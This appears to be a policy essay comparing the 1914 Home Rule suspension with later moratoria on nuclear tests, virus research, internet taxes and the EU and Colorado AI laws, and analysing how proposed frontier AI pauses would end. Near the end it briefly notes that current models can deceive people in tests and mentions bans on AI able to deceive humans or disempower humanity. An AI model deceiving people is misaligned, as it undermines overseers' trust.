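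Ronan Fanning, a historian at University College Dublin, argued that the delay hid a failure that had already happened. In *Why commemorating the Home Rule Bill would be unwise*, he calls the 1914 Home Rule Act "a fudged compromise" that could never have been put into effect as enacted. He traces the problem to a Cabinet meeting on 6 February 1912, where Lloyd George and Winston Churchill proposed excluding Ulster from the bill. Augustine Birrell, the minister responsible for Ireland, spoke against them, although he had told them privately that he expected civil war unless at least part of Ulster was left out. The Cabinet decided to apply the bill to all of Ireland, but to tell Redmond that it might change the terms if new facts or British opinion required it. In Fanning's view, this invited unionists to create the new facts by threatening rebellion. Asquith wrote in September 1913 that he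 had always thought the government would probably have to make a bargain over Ulster.

In Fanning's account, the September 1914 arrangement suspended partition as well as Home Rule. Redmond accepted a delay to the Irish parliament, and Asquith put off the bill that would have excluded Ulster. The political scientist John Coakley, whom the Law Society of Ireland quotes, also thinks that pressure from Ulster and the Conservatives was enough to make changes to the Act's terms unavoidable.

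This evidence is strong because it includes what ministers told one another in private. It shows that they did not expect to govern all of Ulster from Dublin, but not that Home Rule was impossible in the rest of Ireland. The argument that delay destroyed Redmond's party is mainly about the rest of Ireland, so it can be right even if the ministers were right about Ulster. Starting the unamended Act in 1914 would probably have led to fighting in Ulster. The Dublin Review of Books (2014) describes the crisis as about to turn violent when the First World War averted it for a time.

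It is unclear whether Home Rule without some of the northern counties was possible in 1914. The party leaders failed that July to agree on which area to exclude. They did agree two years later, during the suspension, so the delay may have created an opportunity as well as wasting one.

### John Bruton and his critics

John Bruton, taoiseach (prime minister) of Ireland from 1994 to 1997, revived the question at the centenary. In August 2014 he asked the Irish government to commemorate the day Home Rule became law. He called the Easter Rising and the War of Independence "completely unnecessary", according to The Irish Times' *Former taoiseach says Easter Rising unnecessary* (2014).

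Bruton (2014) set out the case in full in *A centenary of a victory for Irish independence*, a speech he gave on the day of Scotland's independence referendum. He offered Scotland as an example of a country that had moved peacefully from Home Rule to a vote on leaving the United Kingdom. He argued that Home Rule was already law in 1916 and would have started after the war, most likely in 26 or 28 of Ireland's 32 counties. Sinn Féin could then have used it as a stepping stone to fuller independence, as Irish governments later used the Treaty of 1921, and thousands of people would not have died. He also thought nationalists in the north would have been better off, because the excluded counties would have stayed under Westminster, where Irish MPs could have objected to discrimination, with no separate parliament in Belfast.

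Fanning's article replied to Bruton's request to the government. According to The Irish Times' *Why we should commemorate the enactment of Home Rule* (2014), Bruton answered that he had never expected Home Rule to cover more than 28 counties and admitted that his account of what would have followed was "counterfactual history and unprovable". He said the same of his opponents' more pessimistic version.

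With this concession he largely answers Fanning's objection about Ulster, but he also changes what he is defending. Home Rule for 28 counties needed the Amending Bill, which Asquith promised but never delivered.

Bruton's evidence that Home Rule was irreversible is also mixed. He cites the statement in the coalition's 1918 manifesto that Home Rule was "upon the statute book". Before the same election, Lloyd George had written almost the same words about the Welsh Church Act. His government then carried out the Welsh Act and repealed the Irish one, so the phrase guaranteed little. But the government replaced the Irish Act with another version of Home Rule, and Bruton is right that by then the main British parties had accepted some kind of Irish parliament.

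Other critics doubted that such a parliament would have led to independence. The Irish Times' *Former taoiseach John Bruton believed Easter Rising unnecessary* (2024) reports that Garret FitzGerald, an earlier taoiseach from Bruton's party whose parents had taken part in the Rising, attacked this line of argument in 2006 as "alternative history gone mad". The Irish Times' *Bruton wrong to claim Ireland could win independence by peaceful means* argues that the 1914 Act gave Ireland no real independence. A reader's letter in The Irish Times, *John Bruton and home rule*, describes what the Act offered as a mild measure of local government and says London was determined to hold the United Kingdom together.

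Bruton expected a Dublin parliament to push constantly to win more powers, as Canada and Australia had. That is plausible, but the British government offered dominion status only in 1921, after two and a half years of fighting. Nobody can know whether it would have offered as much to a peaceful Home Rule parliament, or how long that would have taken.

Bruton blames Home Rule's failure much more on the Rising and Sinn Féin's later refusal to use the Act than on the suspension. But when Irish voters turned to Sinn Féin in December 1918, Home Rule had been law for more than four years and had given them nothing. The delay helps explain why so few voters were still willing to wait, though it does not excuse the violence.

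### What the Welsh comparison can prove

A long delay does not by itself defeat a law, so the suspension alone cannot explain why Home Rule failed. Parliament suspended the Welsh Church Act for more than five years, through a war and two changes of government, and still brought it into force.

It is much harder to say which difference between Ireland and Wales decided the outcome, because there were several at once.

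| Difference | Ireland | Wales | When it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of the law | Amending Bill still to come | Settled, apart from later money problems | Before the suspension |
| Armed opponents | Yes | No | Before the suspension |
| Need for opponents' co-operation | High | Low | Before the suspension |
| Preparation during the delay | Forbidden | Allowed | Under the Suspensory Act |
| Leaders able to make a settlement | Mostly replaced | Mostly unchanged | During the suspension |

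The Welsh case supports both the view that armed opposition in Ulster was decisive and the view that preparation was. A third law, with armed opponents but a settled text, might help to separate these explanations, but the Suspensory Act covered only two laws.

The dates offer only limited evidence. Ulster was armed and the Amending Bill was unsettled before September 1914, so the suspension cannot have caused either problem. Together, the two problems probably made Home Rule for the whole island unworkable.

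Waiting for Home Rule helped weaken Redmond's party, so the party's later collapse is not a separate cause that clears the suspension of blame. How much the wait contributed is uncertain, because the decisions to rebel, to execute the rebels and to extend conscription to Ireland also played a part, and a parliament in Dublin might not have prevented any of them.

Ulster was already able to block the Home Rule that Parliament had enacted, so the suspension probably did not defeat it. The suspension probably did help to defeat Home Rule for 26 counties, which might have replaced it. Redmond's party could plausibly have formed a government for those counties in 1915 but was no longer able to by 1919.

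## What became of other temporary moratoria and postponed laws?

Parliament suspended two laws in 1914, and later brought one into force and replaced the other. A few later measures are similar enough to the Suspensory Act or to an AI pause to compare in detail. The nuclear powers stopped testing their weapons in 1958 and again in the 1990s. American officials twice stopped funding some research on dangerous viruses, and Congress stopped states from taxing internet access. More recently, the European Union and Colorado each passed an AI law and then postponed its main rules before they took effect, much as Parliament did with Home Rule.

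### Nuclear tests

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and the public grew afraid of the fallout. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests, which put the US government under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect a secret test, so he, the British prime minister and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to hold a conference of scientific experts. The experts thought monitoring was feasible. Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October 1958 while the three governments negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. He was willing to renew the suspension a year at a time if inspections were working and disarmament was making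 progress. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped.

The nuclear test moratorium was a set of parallel promises, and each government could extend or withdraw its own. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the one-year American promise by two months so that it would not expire before the Geneva negotiators knew the result of his talks with Khrushchev. Time magazine reported that he overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which disliked the halt mainly because it held up research on compact weapons with less fallout. He let the promise expire at the end of December, saying that the United States was now free to test but would give notice before it did.

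No American test followed, and the halt continued for another twenty months with no set term. Neither side wanted the blame for ending it. The talks were stuck on inspection. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its nuclear strength. President Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, pledged not to resume tests in the air and to try every diplomatic route before resuming them underground. Whether to resume tests dominated his administration's early discussions of arms control, according to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

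The Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium with hardly any warning when it resumed testing on 1 September 1961. On 30 October it exploded a bomb of about fifty megatons, the largest ever. A test series on that scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviet government must have begun preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. The moratorium had lasted 34 months, almost three times as long as Eisenhower had originally offered.

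The agreement the moratorium was meant to produce came two years later, in 1963. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public alarm at the new fallout with forcing the governments to negotiate, though the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 must have helped. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It avoided the dispute over inspection by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The two sides went on testing underground for almost thirty years.

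In October 1992 Congress barred American nuclear tests for nine months, until 1 July 1993. After that the law allowed up to fifteen tests, mostly to check that weapons were safe and reliable, and from October 1996 it banned all tests unless another country tested. In July 1993 President Clinton decided to forgo the permitted tests for the time being, and he extended this pause twice. By 1995 he had promised to continue it until a worldwide test ban treaty took effect.

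The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still has not taken effect. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, but 44 named countries must all ratify it, and the US Senate refused in 1999. In 2026, the Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported in *Договор, не испытанный временем* that a 179th country had recently ratified the treaty but that it was still not in force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the legal bar on American tests. Since then, the American halt has rested only on each president's decision not to test. Burr (2010) notes in *The Test Ban Challenge* that ratifying the treaty would confirm the moratorium, but the moratorium has lasted without ratification.

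The future of the American moratorium on nuclear test explosions became doubtful in the autumn of 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it has many ways of doing so without a nuclear explosion. Later statements from the administration did not make clear which kind of test the president meant. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up with American knowledge. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. The NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, said the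 purpose was to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

The halt to nuclear testing that Congress wrote for nine months has lasted about 34 years. The end of the Cold War is much of the reason it outlasted the 1958 halt. Another reason is that American laboratories learned to maintain their weapons with computer simulations and smaller experiments, whereas in 1959 weapons designers still had work that they could do only through nuclear tests.

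### Research on dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. It can show which mutations to watch for in nature, but it can also create a virus that spreads more easily or kills more people than any natural one. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily, and privately funded work remained legal.

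The pause had no fixed end date and was to last until the government had taken expert advice and adopted a new policy, which took 38 months. In December 2017 the health department met that condition by publishing a framework under which a panel would review the riskiest proposals before they received money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, lifted the pause the same day, and scientists could apply for funding again.

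In 2024 the government issued a broader policy, due to start on 6 May 2025. On 20 January 2025 a new administration told agencies to consider postponing any rules that had not yet taken effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. The day before the policy was due to start, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until the replacement was complete. Universities and other funded institutions had already prepared for the 2024 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

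The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH before it let him go that August, told the American magazine Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the White House to miss its deadline. Some critics of the research, who had welcomed the order, now feared that the administration would never impose meaningful limits.

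The science office approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies. The approval came more than ten months late. The administration published the policy eight days after approving it, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The suspension stayed in force during the delay because the order tied it to the new policy and not to the 120-day deadline. Missing the deadline therefore prolonged the pause, and the order included no penalty or fallback that might have hurried officials.

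The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for some research abroad. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, writes that earlier rules were based on a limited list of pathogens, while this one is based on the possible consequences of an experiment. The policy also adds review and reporting duties for other life-science research. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy calls for officials to monitor the use of AI in hazardous biology but does not ban that use.

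The pauses of 2014 and 2025 had almost the same ending condition, the adoption of a new policy, but nearly opposite outcomes. After the first, the U.S. government could again fund risky experiments that passed a review. After the second, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) declared that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Anyone who agrees to a pause until there is a new policy is agreeing to whatever policy the people in office at the time write. The Unionists of 1914 had a similar complaint about Asquith's promised Amending Bill, since he would not say what would be in it.

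### Taxes on internet access

On 21 October 1998 the US Congress banned state and local taxes on internet access for three years. Stupak (2015), in *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, explains that a state could not add its sales tax to the monthly fee customers paid their internet provider. The Act also barred taxes that singled out online commerce or taxed it more than once. States already taxing access before October 1998 could continue.

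The moratorium was supposed to give a young industry room to grow while Congress decided how states should tax it. The Act set up a nineteen-member advisory commission, which reported in April 2000 but could not reach the two-thirds majority that the law required for formal recommendations. The end of the moratorium did not depend on the commission, but Congress reached the end of the three years without the agreed plan it had hoped for.

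Congress then let the moratorium lapse twice. The first term ended on 21 October 2001, and Congress renewed the moratorium on 28 November. The second ended on 1 November 2003, and Congress took thirteen months to pass a renewal, which it backdated to cover the gap. The amending laws appear in *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023), a copy of the statute from the Multistate Tax Commission, which represents state tax authorities. According to The Tax Adviser (2015), a journal for accountants, President George W. Bush signed the next renewal on 31 October 2007, the day before the moratorium would have expired, after months of hearings on whether to extend it, make it permanent or let it end.

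That renewal lasted seven years. Afterwards Congress passed only short extensions, attached to laws that funded the government. It passed three in 2015, including one for eleven days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015). A member who objected to those eleven days would have had to vote against the whole spending law. Ministers extended the suspension of Home Rule without any vote, but the American renewals suggest that requiring a vote achieves little when legislators can attach the extension to a bill that has to pass.

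There was a serious case for letting the moratorium on internet access taxes end. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that often defends public spending, argued in *Congress Should End, Not Extend, the Ban on State and Local Taxation* that states should decide for themselves whether to tax internet access, as they do with other services. By then the industry hardly needed protection. But households with a connection would have seen an expired moratorium as a possible tax increase, and the gain to state budgets was much less visible to voters.

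Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016, again as part of a larger bill, this time on trade. The Senate passed the bill by 75 votes to 20. The Tax Adviser's *Congress Enacts Permanent Ban on State and Local Internet Taxes* (2016) notes that the negotiators' report on the bill still called the ban a "moratorium". States that had kept their old taxes had until 30 June 2020 to phase them out, according to Mondaq's *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent* (2016). By the time it became permanent, the three-year measure had received at least eight temporary extensions and had lasted more than seventeen years.

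### The European Union's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, with its provisions due to take effect in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover AI used for purposes such as screening job applicants, and AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product. Providers must, among other things, document how these systems work and arrange for human oversight. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products a year later.

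Companies expected to comply mainly by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules, so on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the start. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would apply the rules for stand-alone systems six months after the Commission formally decided that adequate support was available, and those for products after twelve months. The support could be standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. If no decision came in time, the rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

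The proposal therefore had both a condition for ending the delay and a long-stop date, which the Suspensory Act lacked. The Commission could have shortened the delay but not lengthened it. But it would have been judging work that it had partly commissioned and partly written, and the proposal did not define "adequate".

Businesses disliked the uncertainty. The Irish law firm William Fry told clients in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would decide. Because the proposal might not become law before August 2026, the firm advised them to keep preparing for the original date. Under the proposal, a company would have known the latest possible start date but might have had only six months' notice of the actual one.

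The European Parliament voted on its changes to the proposal in March 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Parliament and national ministers adopted the final text in June. It removed the proposal's condition but kept the Commission's two long-stop dates, giving stand-alone systems sixteen more months and products twelve. Leaseurope, a leasing-industry association, calls these "new fixed dates" in *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

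The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes the Commission responsible for having the support ready on time, citing legal certainty and the wish "to avoid further delays". If the standards are late again, the rules will start without them unless the Parliament and ministers pass another law. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the Regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started.

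The delay also increases the number of systems that will remain exempt after the rules start. The AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider that first sells a system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

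Legislators used the same Regulation to change the Act's content. They moved machinery to a separate set of rules, softened the duty to train staff in AI, and banned AI systems that make intimate images of real people without consent. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Supporters say that more time is roughly what they wanted. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the aim as giving companies the standards before the requirements begin.

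The standards bodies had not finished their AI standards by late 2026. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make their work more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The AI Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

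### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in May 2024, but with reservations. He asked legislators to revise it before it took effect on 1 February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). The Act applied to AI used in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing and health care. It required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assess the effects of their systems, and let people appeal. Asquith had likewise put Home Rule on the statute book while promising to amend it before it took effect.

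Colorado legislators could not agree on amendments to the state's AI Act in their regular 2025 session, or in the special session Governor Polis called that August. They agreed only to delay the Act until 30 June 2026, as Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports. The news site HR Dive quoted lawyers who said the delay gave legislators "another chance to amend the law" in 2026.

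Before they could use it, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the Act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* notes that the state's attorney general also confirmed he would not enforce the original law that summer.

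On 14 May, almost exactly two years after signing the first Act, Polis signed its replacement. The new law repeals the old one, which therefore never took effect, and starts on 1 January 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It drops the general duty of care to avoid discrimination and several other broad obligations. EPIC, a privacy group, describes the change in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) as both a repeal of significant parts of the first Act and a further delay. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad support from both parties.

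The approaching start date cannot by itself explain why Colorado's legislators settled in May 2026, even if a deadline prompted the Irish bill of 1920. Colorado's first date had produced only a postponement, and a court order had already removed the immediate threat that the old Act would start in June. Legislators had also been negotiating for two years and faced a lawsuit backed by the federal government. The outcome suited the companies that had objected to the law better than the people who had wanted it in 2024.

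### Comparing the outcomes

| Measure | Stated length | Ending condition | Who could extend it | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, plus two months; then no term | A verified test ban | Each government, for itself | 34 months | Tests resumed; partial ban in 1963 |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Nine months | None at first; later a worldwide treaty | The president | About 34 years so far | Nothing yet; the treaty is not in force |
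| Virus research, 2014 | None | A new policy | The White House | 38 months | Funding allowed after review |
| Virus research, 2025 | None; policy due in 120 days | A new policy | The White House, by finishing late | Over 14 months | Ban on federal funding |
| Internet access taxes, 1998 | Three years | None | Congress | Over 17 years | Permanent ban |
| EU high-risk AI rules | 16 months; 12 for products | Proposed, then dropped | Parliament and ministers, by a new law | Still running | Rules due in 2027 and 2028 |
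| Colorado AI Act | Five months | None | The state legislature | Until repeal in 2026 | Narrower law, due in 2027 |

Only the 1958 nuclear test moratorium ended with a full return to the activity it had paused. Congress made the ban on internet taxes permanent, and the American halt to nuclear tests has become nearly permanent in practice. Both virus pauses and Colorado's postponement led to replacement rules.

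None of the completed halts or postponements ended on the date first set. This doesn't show that temporary measures rarely end on time, because these cases were chosen for their resemblance to the Suspensory Act or an AI pause, and pauses that overrun attract more attention than those that end quietly. Broader research on sunset clauses would be needed to establish how often temporary laws end as planned.

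The cases are more useful for seeing what people did as a date approached. Legislators in Colorado in 2025, in Congress in 2015 and in Brussels in July 2026 acted shortly before a deadline, and each time they found it easiest to agree on another date. The Commission's proposal is the only one in the table that would have let a delay end early if the necessary work was finished, and the legislators rejected that part.

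Colorado's Act ended much as Home Rule did. Legislators passed it before its terms were settled, postponed it while they looked for an amendment, and replaced it before it took effect. The European rules have so far followed the Welsh Church Act more closely. Their main requirements are still on the statute book, and companies can prepare for them during the delay, as the Welsh Church could. But the standards are unfinished, and the first of the new dates is a year away.

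## How would the AI pauses now proposed come to an end?

Most current proposals to pause frontier AI have no end date. Depending on the proposal, the pause would last until scientists agreed that it was safe to go on, Congress passed certain laws, or a new government department was ready to supervise the companies. The best-known proposal to name a period, an open letter of March 2023, asked for at least six months.

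### From six months to no date

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. More than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed, including Elon Musk, according to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that quotes the letter at length.

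The six-month pause was a minimum, as the Suspensory Act's twelve months had been. The signatories wanted the laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. They also wanted more powerful systems to be built only once there was confidence that the risks were manageable. But they did not say who would judge this, or what should happen after six months if the rules were unfinished.

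No major laboratory stopped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5, but OpenAI continued to develop GPT-4. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. By late September, when the minimum six-month pause would have ended, no government had imposed a moratorium. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November, where governments signed a declaration about the risks but did not agree to a halt. The letter may have helped put the subject on their agenda. Because no pause began, it provides no evidence about how one would have ended.

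Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, called the moratorium a terrible idea because he thought that only governments could enforce it and that they did not understand the technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted a worldwide halt with no time limit.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement closer to Yudkowsky's position. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. They wanted the prohibition to last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

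Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was not a moratorium in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. On that view an end date would make little sense, since regulators do not approve a drug because a set number of months has passed. But a drug regulator tells companies what evidence it needs and then makes a decision, while the statement provides neither a standard of evidence nor a regulator. It leaves open how many researchers, and which ones, must agree to form a broad consensus, and whether an opinion poll could show public buy-in or an election would be needed. The wording also makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, so governments could meet both and still keep the prohibition. Some vagueness is fair in a short public statement, but anyone turning it into law would have to settle these questions.

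### Waiting for Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the data centre bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law, but companies could go on training models in the data centres they already had. The definition covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips tend to need.

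Under section 3(b) of the bill, the moratorium would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws that achieve a list of aims, and one of those laws expressly terminated the moratorium. The aims go well beyond safety. The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release. Policies would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities would have to be free to reject them.

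The requirement for an express termination matters more than the list of aims. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could end the moratorium with a single sentence without meeting any of the aims. If it met them all but left out that sentence, the moratorium would continue. The list is the sponsors' opening demand for lifting the moratorium, and their opponents would try to negotiate it down.

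The moratorium would continue without renewal until both Houses passed an Act to end it and the president signed it, or until they overrode his veto. A minority of senators could normally block such an Act, because most bills in the Senate need 60 of 100 votes to close debate. The same rule also makes the moratorium very hard to enact.

Under S. 4214, the energy secretary would report to Congress every quarter on each data centre's water use, emissions, noise, wages and other local effects. Those reports would help legislators judge some of the conditions for new data centres, but would not show whether AI products had become safer or how close Congress was to passing the laws on the list.

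The bill would also ban the United States from exporting hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. This ban has no termination clause, so it would continue for any country still without such laws, even after construction had resumed in America.

### Waiting for a new department

Sanders's second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would temporarily pause frontier AI development itself and permanently ban superintelligence. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It had no bill number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

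The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the department must be "up and running", with rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release.

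It is easier to check whether a department exists than whether scientists agree. But several parties would have some control over when the department was ready. The president nominates a cabinet secretary, the Senate confirms the nominee, Congress provides the money, and companies can challenge new rules in court. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013 because senators who disliked the agency's design blocked nominations. Under the Sanders bill, that kind of obstruction would prolong the pause.

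Opponents of the pause would therefore have a reason to help set up the department, and an equally good reason to fill it with people who would write weak rules quickly. If the bill passed soon, the first secretary would be chosen by President Trump, who that same week repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

"Fully staffed" is also an awkward test, because few agencies ever fill every position. Companies that broke the pause would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. With penalties that severe, developers would want an official announcement that the pause was over, so that they wouldn't have to argue about whether the agency's vacancies meant it was still in force.

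The permanent ban would determine what developers could build after the pause. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first is much wider than the usual meaning, because it includes AI that only equals people. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can reason as well as a person. If he was right, Astra might still be illegal after the pause ended.

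Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes the second only as a warning sign. The difference matters because current models can already deceive people in tests, so a strict ban on that capacity could block much frontier development even after the pause had formally ended.

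The ban on superintelligence has no ending condition, so it would last until Congress repealed it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, made a more limited claim, that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). His view is compatible with lifting the ban if researchers learned how to control such a system, which the signatories of the 2025 statement wanted to allow.

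### Agreements between countries

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement that would stay in force until AI development could proceed without the risks of human extinction, international instability and catastrophic misuse. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Sanders's bill, and tracked AI chips to check that members complied. The agreement would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect.

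The proposed agreement sets no end date. The member governments would have to decide when the risks that prompted the pause had gone, and they might well disagree. Since the agreement depends on the United States and China, either could end it in practice by leaving, much as the Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium in 1961.

In 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, proposed preventing superintelligence for twenty years while governments built new institutions and scientists worked on control. This avoids the complaint that six months is too short to achieve anything, but twenty years is still a guess about how long the research will take.

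Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave firm support to an attempt at slowing down on similar terms. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). These conditions for starting a pause also suggest how one might end, since a company that stops because its rivals have stopped has a reason to restart as soon as one of them does.

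### Limits that officials could set and lift

Members of Congress have also drafted bills that would let officials stop or slow particular developers without a general pause. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the speed of development. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

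The draft would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that CAISI could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what they put into developing frontier models. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

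These would be continuing powers, so the end of each limit would have to be decided separately. CAISI could presumably relax a limit if a company's safeguards improved, or keep it for years. The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described this authority as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Such an order ought to end when the danger does, but someone would still have to decide when the danger had passed.

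Hashim and colleagues think the draft is the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI. Their main objection is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which they call a very long wait given the pace of the technology, though the emergency orders would be available almost immediately. One of the other bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. A refusal would work like a pause for that model, ending only if the regulator changed its mind.

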